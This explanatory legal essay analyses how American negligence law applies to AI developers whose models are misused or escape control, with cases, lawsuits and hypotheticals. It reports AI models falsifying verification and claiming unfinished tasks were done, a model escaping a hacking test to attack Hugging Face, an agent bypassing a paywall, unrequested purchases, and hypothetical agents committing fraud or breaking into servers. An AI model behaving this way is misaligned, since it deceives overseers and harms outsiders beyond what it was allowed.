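# Negligence standards for AI developers whose models are misused or escape control

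## Negligence law and the ways AI models cause harm

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. It is part of tort law, which lets an injured person sue for money even if she had no contract with whoever injured her. American judges developed most negligence law case by case, and each state has its own version. Because the requirement to take reasonable care is so general, it applies to a new activity even before a legislature has written rules for it.

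Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law-review article, that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers under existing American law. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, not only its customers. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have anticipated its general kind, even if the details came as a surprise. So a hospital that never bought a subscription may have a claim if a developer's carelessness with a model led to an attack on the hospital's computers.

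It is much less settled how courts will apply the old tests to this technology. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on general-purpose models. Courts have since taken up a first set of suits. A federal judge in Florida let an early and closely watched one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, go forward in 2025, but the parties agreed to settle by January 2026, before any verdict.

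### What the plaintiff must prove

A delivery driver parks her van at the top of a hill and walks off without setting the parking brake. The van rolls down and breaks a pedestrian's leg. If the pedestrian sues, he must prove five things to win.

The plaintiff must show that the driver owed him a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward him. This is easy to establish in California because the Civil Code puts a general duty of care on everyone, and the state's courts make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them.

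The plaintiff must prove a breach, meaning conduct that falls below the standard of care. The standard is what reasonable care requires in the circumstances. For example, reasonable care requires a driver who parks on a hill to set the parking brake.

The injured man must show factual cause, meaning that he would not have been harmed without the breach. Suppose the brake cable had snapped that morning and the driver had no way of knowing. Pulling the lever would have achieved nothing, so although she was careless not to pull it, her carelessness did not cause his broken leg.

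The plaintiff must also prove legal cause, often called proximate cause, which means that the harm is connected closely enough to the carelessness for the driver to be held responsible. Suppose the van rolls into a hedge, and the next day a man stops to look at the hedge and a roof tile falls on his head. He would have walked on if the driver had set the parking brake. Few courts would make the driver pay, because falling tiles are not among the dangers that parking brakes are meant to prevent.

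Finally, he must show damage, such as the injured leg, the hospital bill and the lost wages. If the van misses him by an inch, he has no negligence claim, however careless the driver was. Likewise, if a model escapes a badly built test environment but harms no one, no one has a negligence claim. Negligence law mainly covers injury to people and property, and purely financial or emotional loss qualifies only in narrower circumstances.

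The standard California jury instruction, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), requires three findings: the defendant was negligent, the plaintiff was harmed, and the negligence was "a substantial factor" in causing that harm. The instruction omits duty because the judge decides it.

The plaintiff must prove every element of negligence by a "preponderance of the evidence", according to the law firm Shouse Law's guide to California claims. This means showing that each element is more likely than not to be true, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal cases. If the jurors find the evidence evenly balanced, the defendant wins.

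The pedestrian can manage this, since he can photograph the van. Someone harmed by an AI model has to prove what happened during a company's training runs and testing, and she will usually depend on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence. Ramakrishnan expects that where a model's behavior was egregious, discovery will tend to turn up enough evidence for the case to reach a jury. He worries that the expense and uncertainty of getting there may shrink settlements or deter people from suing.

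### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

The judge decides whether a duty existed and states the standard of care in general terms. The jury then applies that standard to the facts, unless they are so clear that reasonable people could not differ, and decides whether any breach caused the harm.

Both judges and juries consider foreseeability, which causes a good deal of confusion. A California judge deciding whether there is a duty asks whether a category of conduct, such as leaving vehicles unsecured on hills, tends to injure people. The jury asks whether this particular driver should have expected trouble on this particular hill. It may then consider foreseeability again to decide whether the injury was connected closely enough to the driver's conduct to count as legally caused.

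In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), the California Supreme Court defended having judges decide duty and juries decide breach. It reasoned that a judge who decided duty on the detailed facts of one case would really be deciding breach, and so taking that question from the jury. This division matters greatly to AI developers because a ruling that no duty exists ends the case before a jury hears it, and other developers in the same position will cite the ruling. A jury's finding that one company took adequate care has little effect beyond that company's case.

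### Where care can fail in a model's life

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. Its weights are the huge set of numbers that determine which output each input produces. In training, a computer starts with more or less random weights, uses the model to predict the next word in a text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this on much of the text on the internet. Engineers don't write the weights by hand and can't read them the way a car maker can read a drawing of the brakes, so to learn how a model behaves, its developer mostly has to run it and observe the results.

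After this first phase, developers train the model further by trial and error, rewarding outputs that score well. If they are careless about the scoring, they reward outputs that fool the scorer. Ramakrishnan cites a 2026 risk report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which companies described models "falsifying verification" and telling users that unfinished tasks were finished. METR inferred that such training incentives caused this behavior.

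Testing comes next, though it overlaps with training. Developers test for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and for bad tendencies, such as encouraging a suicidal user. A model that passes may still be dangerous, because a little extra training or added software can improve its performance considerably, so people may discover what it can do only after release. The tests can also be dangerous. Testing whether a model can break into computers requires letting it try, and the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face began in such a test at OpenAI.

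An AI model's weights are stored as files. Anyone who copies them has the model and, with modest technical skill, can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A developer that secures the weights poorly against a disgruntled employee or a foreign intelligence service may therefore breach its duty of care, even if it never meant to release them.

Developers also use models inside the company to write research code and check other models, which lawyers call internal deployment. It is easy to overlook because no customer is involved, but the models are often the newest and the least scrutinized by outsiders.

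A developer's choice of release method largely determines what it can do after release. In a closed release, users reach the model through a website or a programming interface while the weights stay with the company. In an open-weight release, the company posts the weights online for anyone to download, copy and alter. Ramakrishnan uses the more common term "open-source" but concedes that "open-weight" is arguably more accurate. Open-weight release greatly benefits outside researchers, since some safety research is impossible without the weights, but nobody can recall the weights once they are posted. Structured access falls between the two and gives different users different degrees of access. Anthropic took this approach with a powerful recent model, supplying it to certain parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely.

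Monitoring after release is the last stage at which a developer can fail to take care. A closed developer can look for suspicious requests, suspend accounts and retrain the model when a flaw appears. The UK's AI Security Institute, which Ramakrishnan quotes, has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so there is plenty of this work to do. An open-weight developer can do almost none of it for copies that other people run. It has to take nearly all its care before release, and a court judging it will look mostly at that period.

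AI agents increase the potential for harm at every stage. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. OpenAI's guide, quoted in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". A person has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before it does damage, whereas an agent can do the damage directly. In a harmless example from 2025, OpenAI's Operator bought $31 worth of eggs on a user's credit card without any instruction that warranted the purchase.

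### Misuse and loss of control

The van on the hill in the earlier example might roll away by itself. Or the driver might leave the keys in the ignition, and a thief might drive off and run someone over. The driver is careless in both cases, but in the second she can blame the thief.

AI cases divide in the same way. In misuse cases, a person uses a model to cause harm. In one of van der Merwe and colleagues' hypotheticals, a company releases a model without carefully checking how people might abuse it and without effective safeguards. A criminal uses it to build a computer worm that he could not have built otherwise, and the worm does millions of dollars in damage.

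Loss of control occurs when a model acts outside the limits its developer set without a person directing it to. The same article gives a hypothetical example in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. The user did not want this, and neither the user nor the developer predicted it, though the developer arguably should have.

The difference matters because in the worm case a human wrongdoer comes between the developer and the victim. The developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts sometimes agree and treat the crime as a superseding cause, a later act that relieves the earlier careless party of liability. Some courts have gone further and protected gun manufacturers even from claims over misuse the manufacturers could foresee. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* mentions more than 30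 suits against OpenAI over the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which a gunman likewise came between the developer and the victims.

In the bank case, the user is innocent, and the model is not a legal person whom a court could order to pay. The dispute is therefore about what the developer should have expected, what it did about it, and whether doing more would have helped.

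Some cases will involve both misuse and loss of control. If a criminal sends an agent to rob one company and the agent goes on to rob six more without being told to, the first robbery is misuse and the others look like loss of control. A court would probably have to consider each victim's claim separately.

### What a reasoning trace is

Many current models write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer or act. An agent trying to open a locked file might write "the password failed, so look for a backup copy". Plaintiffs would want the trace because, to a lawyer, it looks like a record of why the model acted as it did.

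Models' written reasoning calls for some caution because of how they learn to produce it. Ramakrishnan describes developers giving a model problems with checkable answers, letting it generate many attempts, and reinforcing the patterns of reasoning that lead to correct answers. Models trained this way learn to write long intermediate passages because doing so raises their success rate on hard problems. The training rewards correct answers, but nothing in it directly rewards an accurate account of how the model reached them.

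A model computes through a huge series of multiplications involving its weights. The trace is text that this computation produces word by word, just as it produces the final answer, and is not a readout of the computation itself. The trace has some influence on the computation, because each word becomes part of the input for the next. But most of the computation between words never appears in the text. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how well a trace reflects what produced the behavior, and it can be high or low.

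The developer of a closed model can usually see the full trace, because the model runs on computers the developer controls. Ordinary users often see only a summary, or nothing. Whoever runs an open-weight model can normally read the full trace, but the original developer sees none of it unless that person shares it. In a typical lawsuit over a closed model, the plaintiff therefore has to request the trace from the defendant.

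### Negligence beside the other claims in current lawsuits

Anyone who reads the complaints now on file will find negligence mixed with several other theories, or missing.

- Strict liability makes a defendant pay without proof of carelessness, as with storing explosives in a populated area.
- Products liability is a set of special rules, some strict and some close to negligence, for harm from defective products that a business sells or distributes.
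- Public nuisance concerns conduct that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people.
- A statutory claim rests on the breach of a rule that a legislature wrote, and it requires only what that statute requires.

The same facts can support more than one of these claims. A person hurt by a product can also sue in negligence, but under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025) she must show that the defendant was careless in designing, making or supplying the product, not just that it was defective.

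Lawyers tend to plead every legal theory that might succeed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs from a single week in October. Three private suits from that month allege product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy and wrongful death, among other claims, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). In an earlier suit, Florida treats ChatGPT as both a defective product and a public nuisance, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*.

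Two prominent suits over loss of control do not rely on negligence. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups are suing five AI companies only under California's Unfair Competition Law. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges public nuisance as well as violations of that law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state seeks court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

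The damage element of negligence probably explains part of this. The groups allege incidents that include a false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Both are alarming, but it is hard to identify anyone physically injured by either.

California's case against OpenAI borrows the language of negligence. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the attorney general's office calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had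 ruled on the allegations when the state filed suit.

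## Deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence over the July 2026 attack, a judge would first have to decide whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care. California's general duty, in section 1714 of the Civil Code, makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. The duty applies even without a sale, a contract or earlier dealings between the two sides.

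### The general duty

In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the California Supreme Court listed seven policy considerations that can justify an exception to the general duty of care. The case involved a guest who cut his hand on a cracked bathroom tap that his host knew about and had not mentioned. Three considerations concern the link between conduct and injury: how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff was injured, and how closely the conduct and the injury are connected. The other four are moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden a duty would put on defendants and the community, and the availability and cost of insurance.

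A judge might apply these factors to developers who test whether a model can break into computers. Harm to outsiders is foreseeable because the developer has asked the model to break in. The connection is also close, since the attack starts from the developer's own machines. *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* (tv3.lt) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. If he can prove this allegation, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen such attacks.

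A judge would probably see no good reason to exempt these tests as a whole from a duty of care. The developer's best argument is that a duty would burden the community, because a developer that fears lawsuits might run fewer of the tests society wants and release models it understands less well. But a duty of reasonable care allows testing as long as the developer contains it properly, and a jury can decide what proper containment required in a particular case.

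The duty can also reach people who never went near the defendant. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), workers carried asbestos fibers home on their clothes, and relatives who breathed them in fell ill. The California Supreme Court held that the employers owed a duty to members of the workers' households. It refused to extend that duty to friends and visitors, partly because the number of possible claims would have been unmanageable. An AI developer facing thousands of plaintiffs would no doubt ask for a similar limit.

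### Creating a danger and failing to rescue

In most American states, a passer-by who sees a stranger drowning has no legal duty to help. The general duty of care covers dangers that people create and does not usually require them to rescue others from dangers they had no part in. The main exceptions are special relationships, such as the one between a school and its pupils, and cases where someone has already taken on the job of protecting the victim.

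In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), young athletes sued two sports bodies for failing to protect them from an abusive coach. People generally have no duty to protect others from a third party. The California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must therefore first establish an exception, such as a special relationship. The judge considers the *Rowland* factors only if they do, and those factors can remove a duty but can't create one. One of the two sports bodies won because the athletes hadn't established an exception.

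Lawyers therefore argue over whether the defendant created the danger. *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) helps plaintiffs. A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to catch up with a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station argued that it had no duty to control the teenagers. The court held that the station's contest had created the risk, so the victim's family did not need to prove a special relationship.

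A company that trains and releases a dangerous model resembles the radio station more than the passer-by, but a plaintiff can lose the benefit of that comparison by how she describes her complaint. If she says the company should have warned the police about a user, she is asking for something close to a rescue. In the suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI denies owing any such duty. If she says instead that the company built a model that helped the user plan an attack, she is complaining about a danger the company created. Loss of control cases rarely raise this difficulty, because the developer's own model does the damage.

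### Why lost money and distress are different

Courts are far more reluctant to apply the general duty to purely economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to the plaintiff or damage to her property.

In the English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a power cable, and a factory had to stop work with metal still in its furnace. The court awarded the factory £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It refused another £1,767 for four batches that the factory could not start while the power was off. Those lost profits were just as real and foreseeable, but they did not result from damage to the factory's property.

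California takes broadly the same approach. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of residents out of the area, local shops sued the gas company for lost trade. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019, in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*. Physical damage has a natural limit, but financial losses spread from each business to its suppliers, its staff and the places where they spend their wages, and the court could find no sensible place to cut off liability.

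Most exceptions involve a special relationship between the two sides. For example, a client can sue her accountant for careless advice. If the two sides have a contract, courts usually let it govern financial losses.

American courts allow claims for emotional distress alone only in limited situations, and Ramakrishnan describes the main ones. The plaintiff may have watched someone carelessly kill a close relative, or may have been in physical danger herself. A few relationships also qualify, such as a mortician's with the family of the dead, but a seller's relationship with a buyer rarely does. He cites a New Jersey case in which the court held that a restaurant that served meat to vegetarians owed them no duty of care over their distress.

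This rule affects the chatbot suits differently. Tech Justice Law filed three of them in San Francisco in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by the chatbot left them with psychosis, IT-Online reports. Habib's death is plainly a physical injury, but Hill and Works can expect more argument over duty. Their lawyers will presumably say that psychosis is an illness and not mere distress. English courts draw the same distinction and allow claims for mental harm only when the plaintiff has a recognized psychiatric illness.

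### An agent that defrauds and an agent that destroys

Suppose the owner of a small online shop tells an AI agent to keep the business profitable. The agent poses as a bank and persuades a retired teacher to transfer $30,000. The owner did not ask for this and does not know about it. The developer could have discovered the model's tendency to defraud people by running a routine test, but skipped the test to save a week.

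The teacher can show carelessness, cause and loss, but her negligence claim against the developer probably fails because she has lost only money and never dealt with the company. Ramakrishnan, who uses a similar example, compares the developer to the accountants in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). They carelessly approved a client's accounts, a lender relied on their report, and New York's highest court refused to make them pay for the lender's losses. He concedes the two cases feel very different but finds nothing in the existing rule that distinguishes them.

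Suing for fraud does not help her either. Fraud requires someone who knew that the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and neither the owner nor the developer made any statement to her. The agent did, but it is not a legal person. She may be able to make the owner return the $30,000 if he still has it, but she may get nothing if he has spent it and gone bankrupt.

Suppose the agent instead breaks into a rival shop's server and overwrites the software that controls the hardware, which ruins the machine. The general duty applies because the agent damaged the rival's property, even though the rival has never heard of the developer. If the rival proves the other elements, it can recover the $20,000 cost of a new server and the $150,000 in orders it lost while its website was down, because those losses followed from the damage. A courier firm that would have delivered the orders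 has no claim for its lost fees.

The result is less clear if the agent leaves the server intact. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a database without harming it, forcing the owner to spend heavily on investigation and security. He thinks tort law currently gives the owner nothing, and cites *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). In that case a former employee sent mass emails to Intel's staff, and the California Supreme Court rejected the company's claim because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor stopped them working properly. An agent that deletes files but leaves the machine working falls between damaging a computer and merely entering it, and it is unsettled whether lost data count as damaged property.

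So the firm with a broken server can sue, while the teacher who lost her savings probably can't.

### Ramakrishnan's proposal to widen the duty

Ramakrishnan rejects, as too broad, general duties for developers to avoid causing financial loss or severe distress. A general duty to avoid distress might let users sue OpenAI for withdrawing GPT-4o in 2025, which left some of them grief-stricken. He also rejects a general duty to avoid enabling fraud by others, because it would expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit whenever a former pupil used programming skills to steal.

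Under his narrower proposal, courts would require developers to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable person did them. Intentional torts are deliberate wrongs such as fraud and false imprisonment. The retired teacher would then have a claim, but she would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

Ramakrishnan first argues that leading developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behavior, and governments may have held back from regulating them partly for that reason. This is the weakest part of his case because courts normally hold someone to a promise only if the person suing relied on it, and he admits that the victim would have trouble showing this.

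His argument from the developer's role is more persuasive. A developer makes the agent and shapes its tendencies, which is more than giving a criminal an opportunity. He finds support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let the victim of a banker's fraud sue the bank that employed him. The bank allegedly knew, or should have known, that he was at special risk of committing fraud. The majority allowed the claim despite the dissent's objection that this was a textbook case of pure economic loss. It seems odd to excuse a developer from a duty over an agent it built when a bank can owe one over an employee.

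The strongest objection is that the proposal removes the requirement to prove a guilty state of mind, which keeps fraud and other intentional torts within bounds. Models often make false statements, and most are errors. If a model tells a thousand investors that a failing company is sound, a court would have to decide whether this is more like a lie or an honest mistake, and it isn't obvious how to tell with a model. If the court ignores state of mind, the developer owes a duty over every false statement that costs someone money. That is close to the unlimited liability the *Ultramares* court feared, but on the scale of hundreds of millions of users.

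Ramakrishnan's partial answer is to start with victims who reasonably relied on the model, and he recognizes that going beyond them risks "indeterminate" liability. Legislatures have also begun to compare models' conduct with people's. A 2025 California statute requires large developers to publish their plans for handling certain catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. But the statute uses this comparison only to define what developers must plan for, and it doesn't decide who can sue them.

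Courts could sensibly begin with clear cases, such as an agent that impersonates a bank, and exclude ordinary false statements. Ramakrishnan goes further. He sees an equally compelling case for a duty when models publish people's secrets, and a plausible one when a customer-service model makes an offer its owner never authorized. These extensions look much harder to limit. All of this is still a proposal, so a plaintiff whose loss is purely financial can't count on it.

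### Section 230, free speech and terms of service

Even if the ordinary rules impose a duty, the developer may have a defense that ends the case early. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people can rarely sue a social media company over a user's post.

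The defense fits AI models badly because a chatbot composes its own answers, which makes it hard to describe them as someone else's information. The developer could reply that the model merely rearranges what people have written online. That argument has some force when a model quotes a web page, but very little when it writes a suicide note for a teenager. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) rates the defense as highly unlikely to succeed, because plaintiffs now aim their claims at design features.

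The First Amendment's protection of speech gives developers a better argument. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, have asked a federal judge to dismiss 41 suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, partly on the ground that the amendment protects chatbot conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) reports that in the suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information. One victim's widow has replied that free speech does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

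Each side can cite older cases. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after using a mushroom guide to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, largely because such a duty would discourage people from publishing ideas. The radio station in *Weirum* also claimed free speech, but the California Supreme Court ruled against it because it saw no reason to excuse a physical injury just because words had caused it.

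The developer's position is strongest when a model has repeated accurate, publicly available facts. It is weaker when a model has encouraged a particular person to do something dangerous. It is weakest when an agent breaks into a server, because that is conduct rather than speech.

Disclaimers in a developer's terms of service can affect a user's suit, though California courts generally refuse to enforce a waiver of liability for gross negligence, which is an extreme departure from ordinary care. A child who agreed to the terms can usually cancel the contract. A stranger such as the rival shop never agreed to the terms, so they do not affect its claim. A developer's contract with a business customer can determine which of the two ends up paying, but it can't take away the stranger's right to sue.

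### What *Garcia* decided

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test of these defenses in a lawsuit against an AI company. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that the design of the company's chatbot had made him harmfully dependent on it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims for defective design and failure to warn go forward.

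The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words as speech. According to National Law Review, the judge let the company raise its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the words were protected speech.

Lawyers disagree about whether she also decided that the chatbot was a product. National Law Review reports that she treated it as one because the allegations focused on specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defense side, describes the question as still open. This question matters less in negligence, where the duty concerns careless conduct, whether the company was selling a product or a service.

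On either reading, the ruling has limited weight. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint must assume that its factual allegations are true, and the parties settled before Garcia had the chance to prove hers. A Florida trial judge's ruling also does not bind California courts.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

A case against two social media companies got much further. Ortutay (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days before finding, on 25 March 2026, that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. The plaintiff was a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child and later suffered from depression and anxiety, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

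The jury awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and made Meta responsible for 70% of it. It also found that both companies had acted with malice, the Daily Journal reports, which allowed it to award punitive damages, extra money meant to punish and deter. It awarded $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). On questions about the companies' negligence, jurors sided with the plaintiff ten to two, one vote more than the nine required for a California civil verdict.

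The plaintiff reached the jury because the judge separated design from content. Section 230 covers the videos that users post, but the companies chose the features that were meant to hold users' attention. In November 2025 the judge refused to end the litigation on Section 230 grounds (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). Judge Carolyn Kuhl used the same reasoning when she denied the companies a new trial on 9 June 2026, noting that the court had repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content (CNA, *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*).

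The verdict shows that a claim based on design can survive Section 230 in California and persuade a jury, even when the injury is psychological. Other courts may be less receptive. Mondaq reports that a federal judge in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings in December 2025 because she read that state's law as requiring a physical injury for product liability. The Los Angeles verdict is not binding precedent, and Meta and YouTube have appealed it, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

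Design is also harder to separate from content in a chatbot. Endless scrolling works the same way whatever the videos show, but a chatbot's tendency to flatter users, though a design choice, appears only in the chatbot's words. This makes little difference under Section 230, since the words aren't someone else's. It matters more under the First Amendment, because the developer can argue that the plaintiff is really complaining about speech.

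### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

As far as is publicly known, the California court best placed to decide whether a chatbot developer owes its users a duty of care has not yet done so. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve suits against OpenAI into one proceeding, JCCP No. 5431, and recommended San Francisco as its site. His order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026) paused the suits until a trial judge took charge and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. Defendants usually use such challenges to argue that they owed no duty.

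OpenAI supported combining the cases, while the plaintiffs in two of them, including the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, opposed it. Of the eight suits in the original request, five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four use the alleged breach of a criminal law against encouraging suicide to support their negligence claims. In California, such a breach can help prove carelessness, but the plaintiff must still establish a duty from another source.

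No ruling on duty in these cases had been reported by December 2026, though the court's files may contain unreported orders. In April, a federal judge in San Francisco let a related suit against OpenAI continue, brought for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. But that ruling was about whether the suit could run alongside a state case over the mother's death, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

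Courts may answer this question sooner in the shooting cases. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked a Florida federal court in November to dismiss the amended Florida State suits. On 17 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear a request to move the Tumbler Ridge cases to British Columbia. If she agrees, a Canadian court could decide whether OpenAI owed those victims a duty.

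## Finding the standard of care

Once a judge has decided that a developer owed a duty of care, the jury decides how much care was enough. The legal test is what a reasonable developer would have done in the same circumstances. To help the jury apply this test, lawyers point to industry custom, technical standards, statutes and the developer's own promises. Only a statute can come close to settling the question by itself, and the jury may accept or reject the other evidence.

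### The reasonable developer

The standard of care is objective, so a developer that did its best can still be negligent. Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) compares this with driving, where the law expects the same care from a newly licensed teenager as from a professional racing driver. Similarly, a developer can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know about a technique that others commonly use.

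The standard of care takes account of the knowledge a job requires. Choi suggests that a court might expect a model designer to know what someone with a doctorate in machine learning knows, but expect much less of someone who cleans training data. The companies that train the most advanced models employ many of the field's leading experts, so a jury can expect a lot of those companies. They must also act on what they have learned themselves. If a developer's tests show that a model tends to attack computers outside the test, the developer has to respond even if no other company has noticed the problem.

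Choi would not expect a reasonable developer to use cutting-edge research that few people have put into practice. Suppose a university group publishes a method in May for detecting deceptive models, and a developer releases a model in June without using it. That is probably not careless, because nobody yet knows whether the method works on other models. If others had used the method successfully for two years, the same omission would be much harder to defend.

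Fathom, an organization that campaigns for independent checks on AI, doubts that jurors can make these judgments well, because they have no technical training and may have to decide what a company should have done years earlier in a field that has since changed completely. Juries already face this difficulty in cases about surgery and aircraft design, where expert witnesses help them. Fathom's better argument is that verdicts come too late to guide developers, who may be using quite different methods by the time a court rules on one generation of models.

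### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

In March 1928, the T.J. Hooper and another tug were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that heard them took shelter. These two tugs had no working receivers. Their owner pointed out that most tug companies did not supply receivers.

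In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radio receivers to pick up weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Receivers were cheap and reliable, and tugs towing barges were poorly equipped to ride out a storm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the decision depended on the cost of a receiver relative to the value of the cargo lost for lack of one, a comparison Hand later expressed as the Hand formula.

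California follows the same approach. Its standard jury instruction on custom tells jurors that following a custom doesn't excuse unreasonable conduct, and that they should consider whether the custom itself is reasonable.

Suppose that no AI laboratory uses an automatic cutoff that disconnects its test machines as soon as a model contacts an outside server. Banks have used similar cutoffs for years, and one would cost a laboratory $50,000 a year. During a test of a model's hacking ability, the model escapes and wrecks a hospital's servers. The developer can't win just by proving that its rivals had no cutoff either. The hospital will argue that the cutoff, like the radios missing from the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper*, was affordable, already on sale and known to work.

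The rivals' practice still helps the developer a little. If a dozen expert companies all left out the cutoff, they may have had a good reason, such as false alarms that ruined the tests. But the developer has to explain that reason to the jury.

Now suppose every leading laboratory except one has someone watching these tests around the clock, and a model escapes from that laboratory at night. The custom is strong evidence for the hospital because it shows that the precaution was practical and that companies under the same commercial pressure thought it worth paying for. The laboratory might still have a good answer, for example that it had physically disconnected its test machines from every outside network and reasonably believed that a night watch would add little. If its only answer is that a night shift costs too much, the jury will probably find a breach.

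Custom is a less reliable guide in AI than it was in shipping. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and they keep much of their safety work secret, so a plaintiff may need discovery from a defendant's rivals to learn what the custom is.

Industry custom can also become less safe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If custom alone fixed the standard of care, developers could reduce what they owed the public by all relaxing their precautions, but *The T.J. Hooper* prevents this by allowing courts to find an entire industry's custom negligent.

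### Technical standards

Expert bodies publish voluntary technical standards for companies. The best known American one for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Kierans and colleagues argue that such standards already carry legal force through tort law, because American courts look for reasonable practice, not merely common practice.

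A jury can treat departure from a respected standard as evidence of carelessness, and Choi notes that compliance can be persuasive evidence of care. Neither is automatic proof, so "legal force" slightly overstates the effect of these standards.

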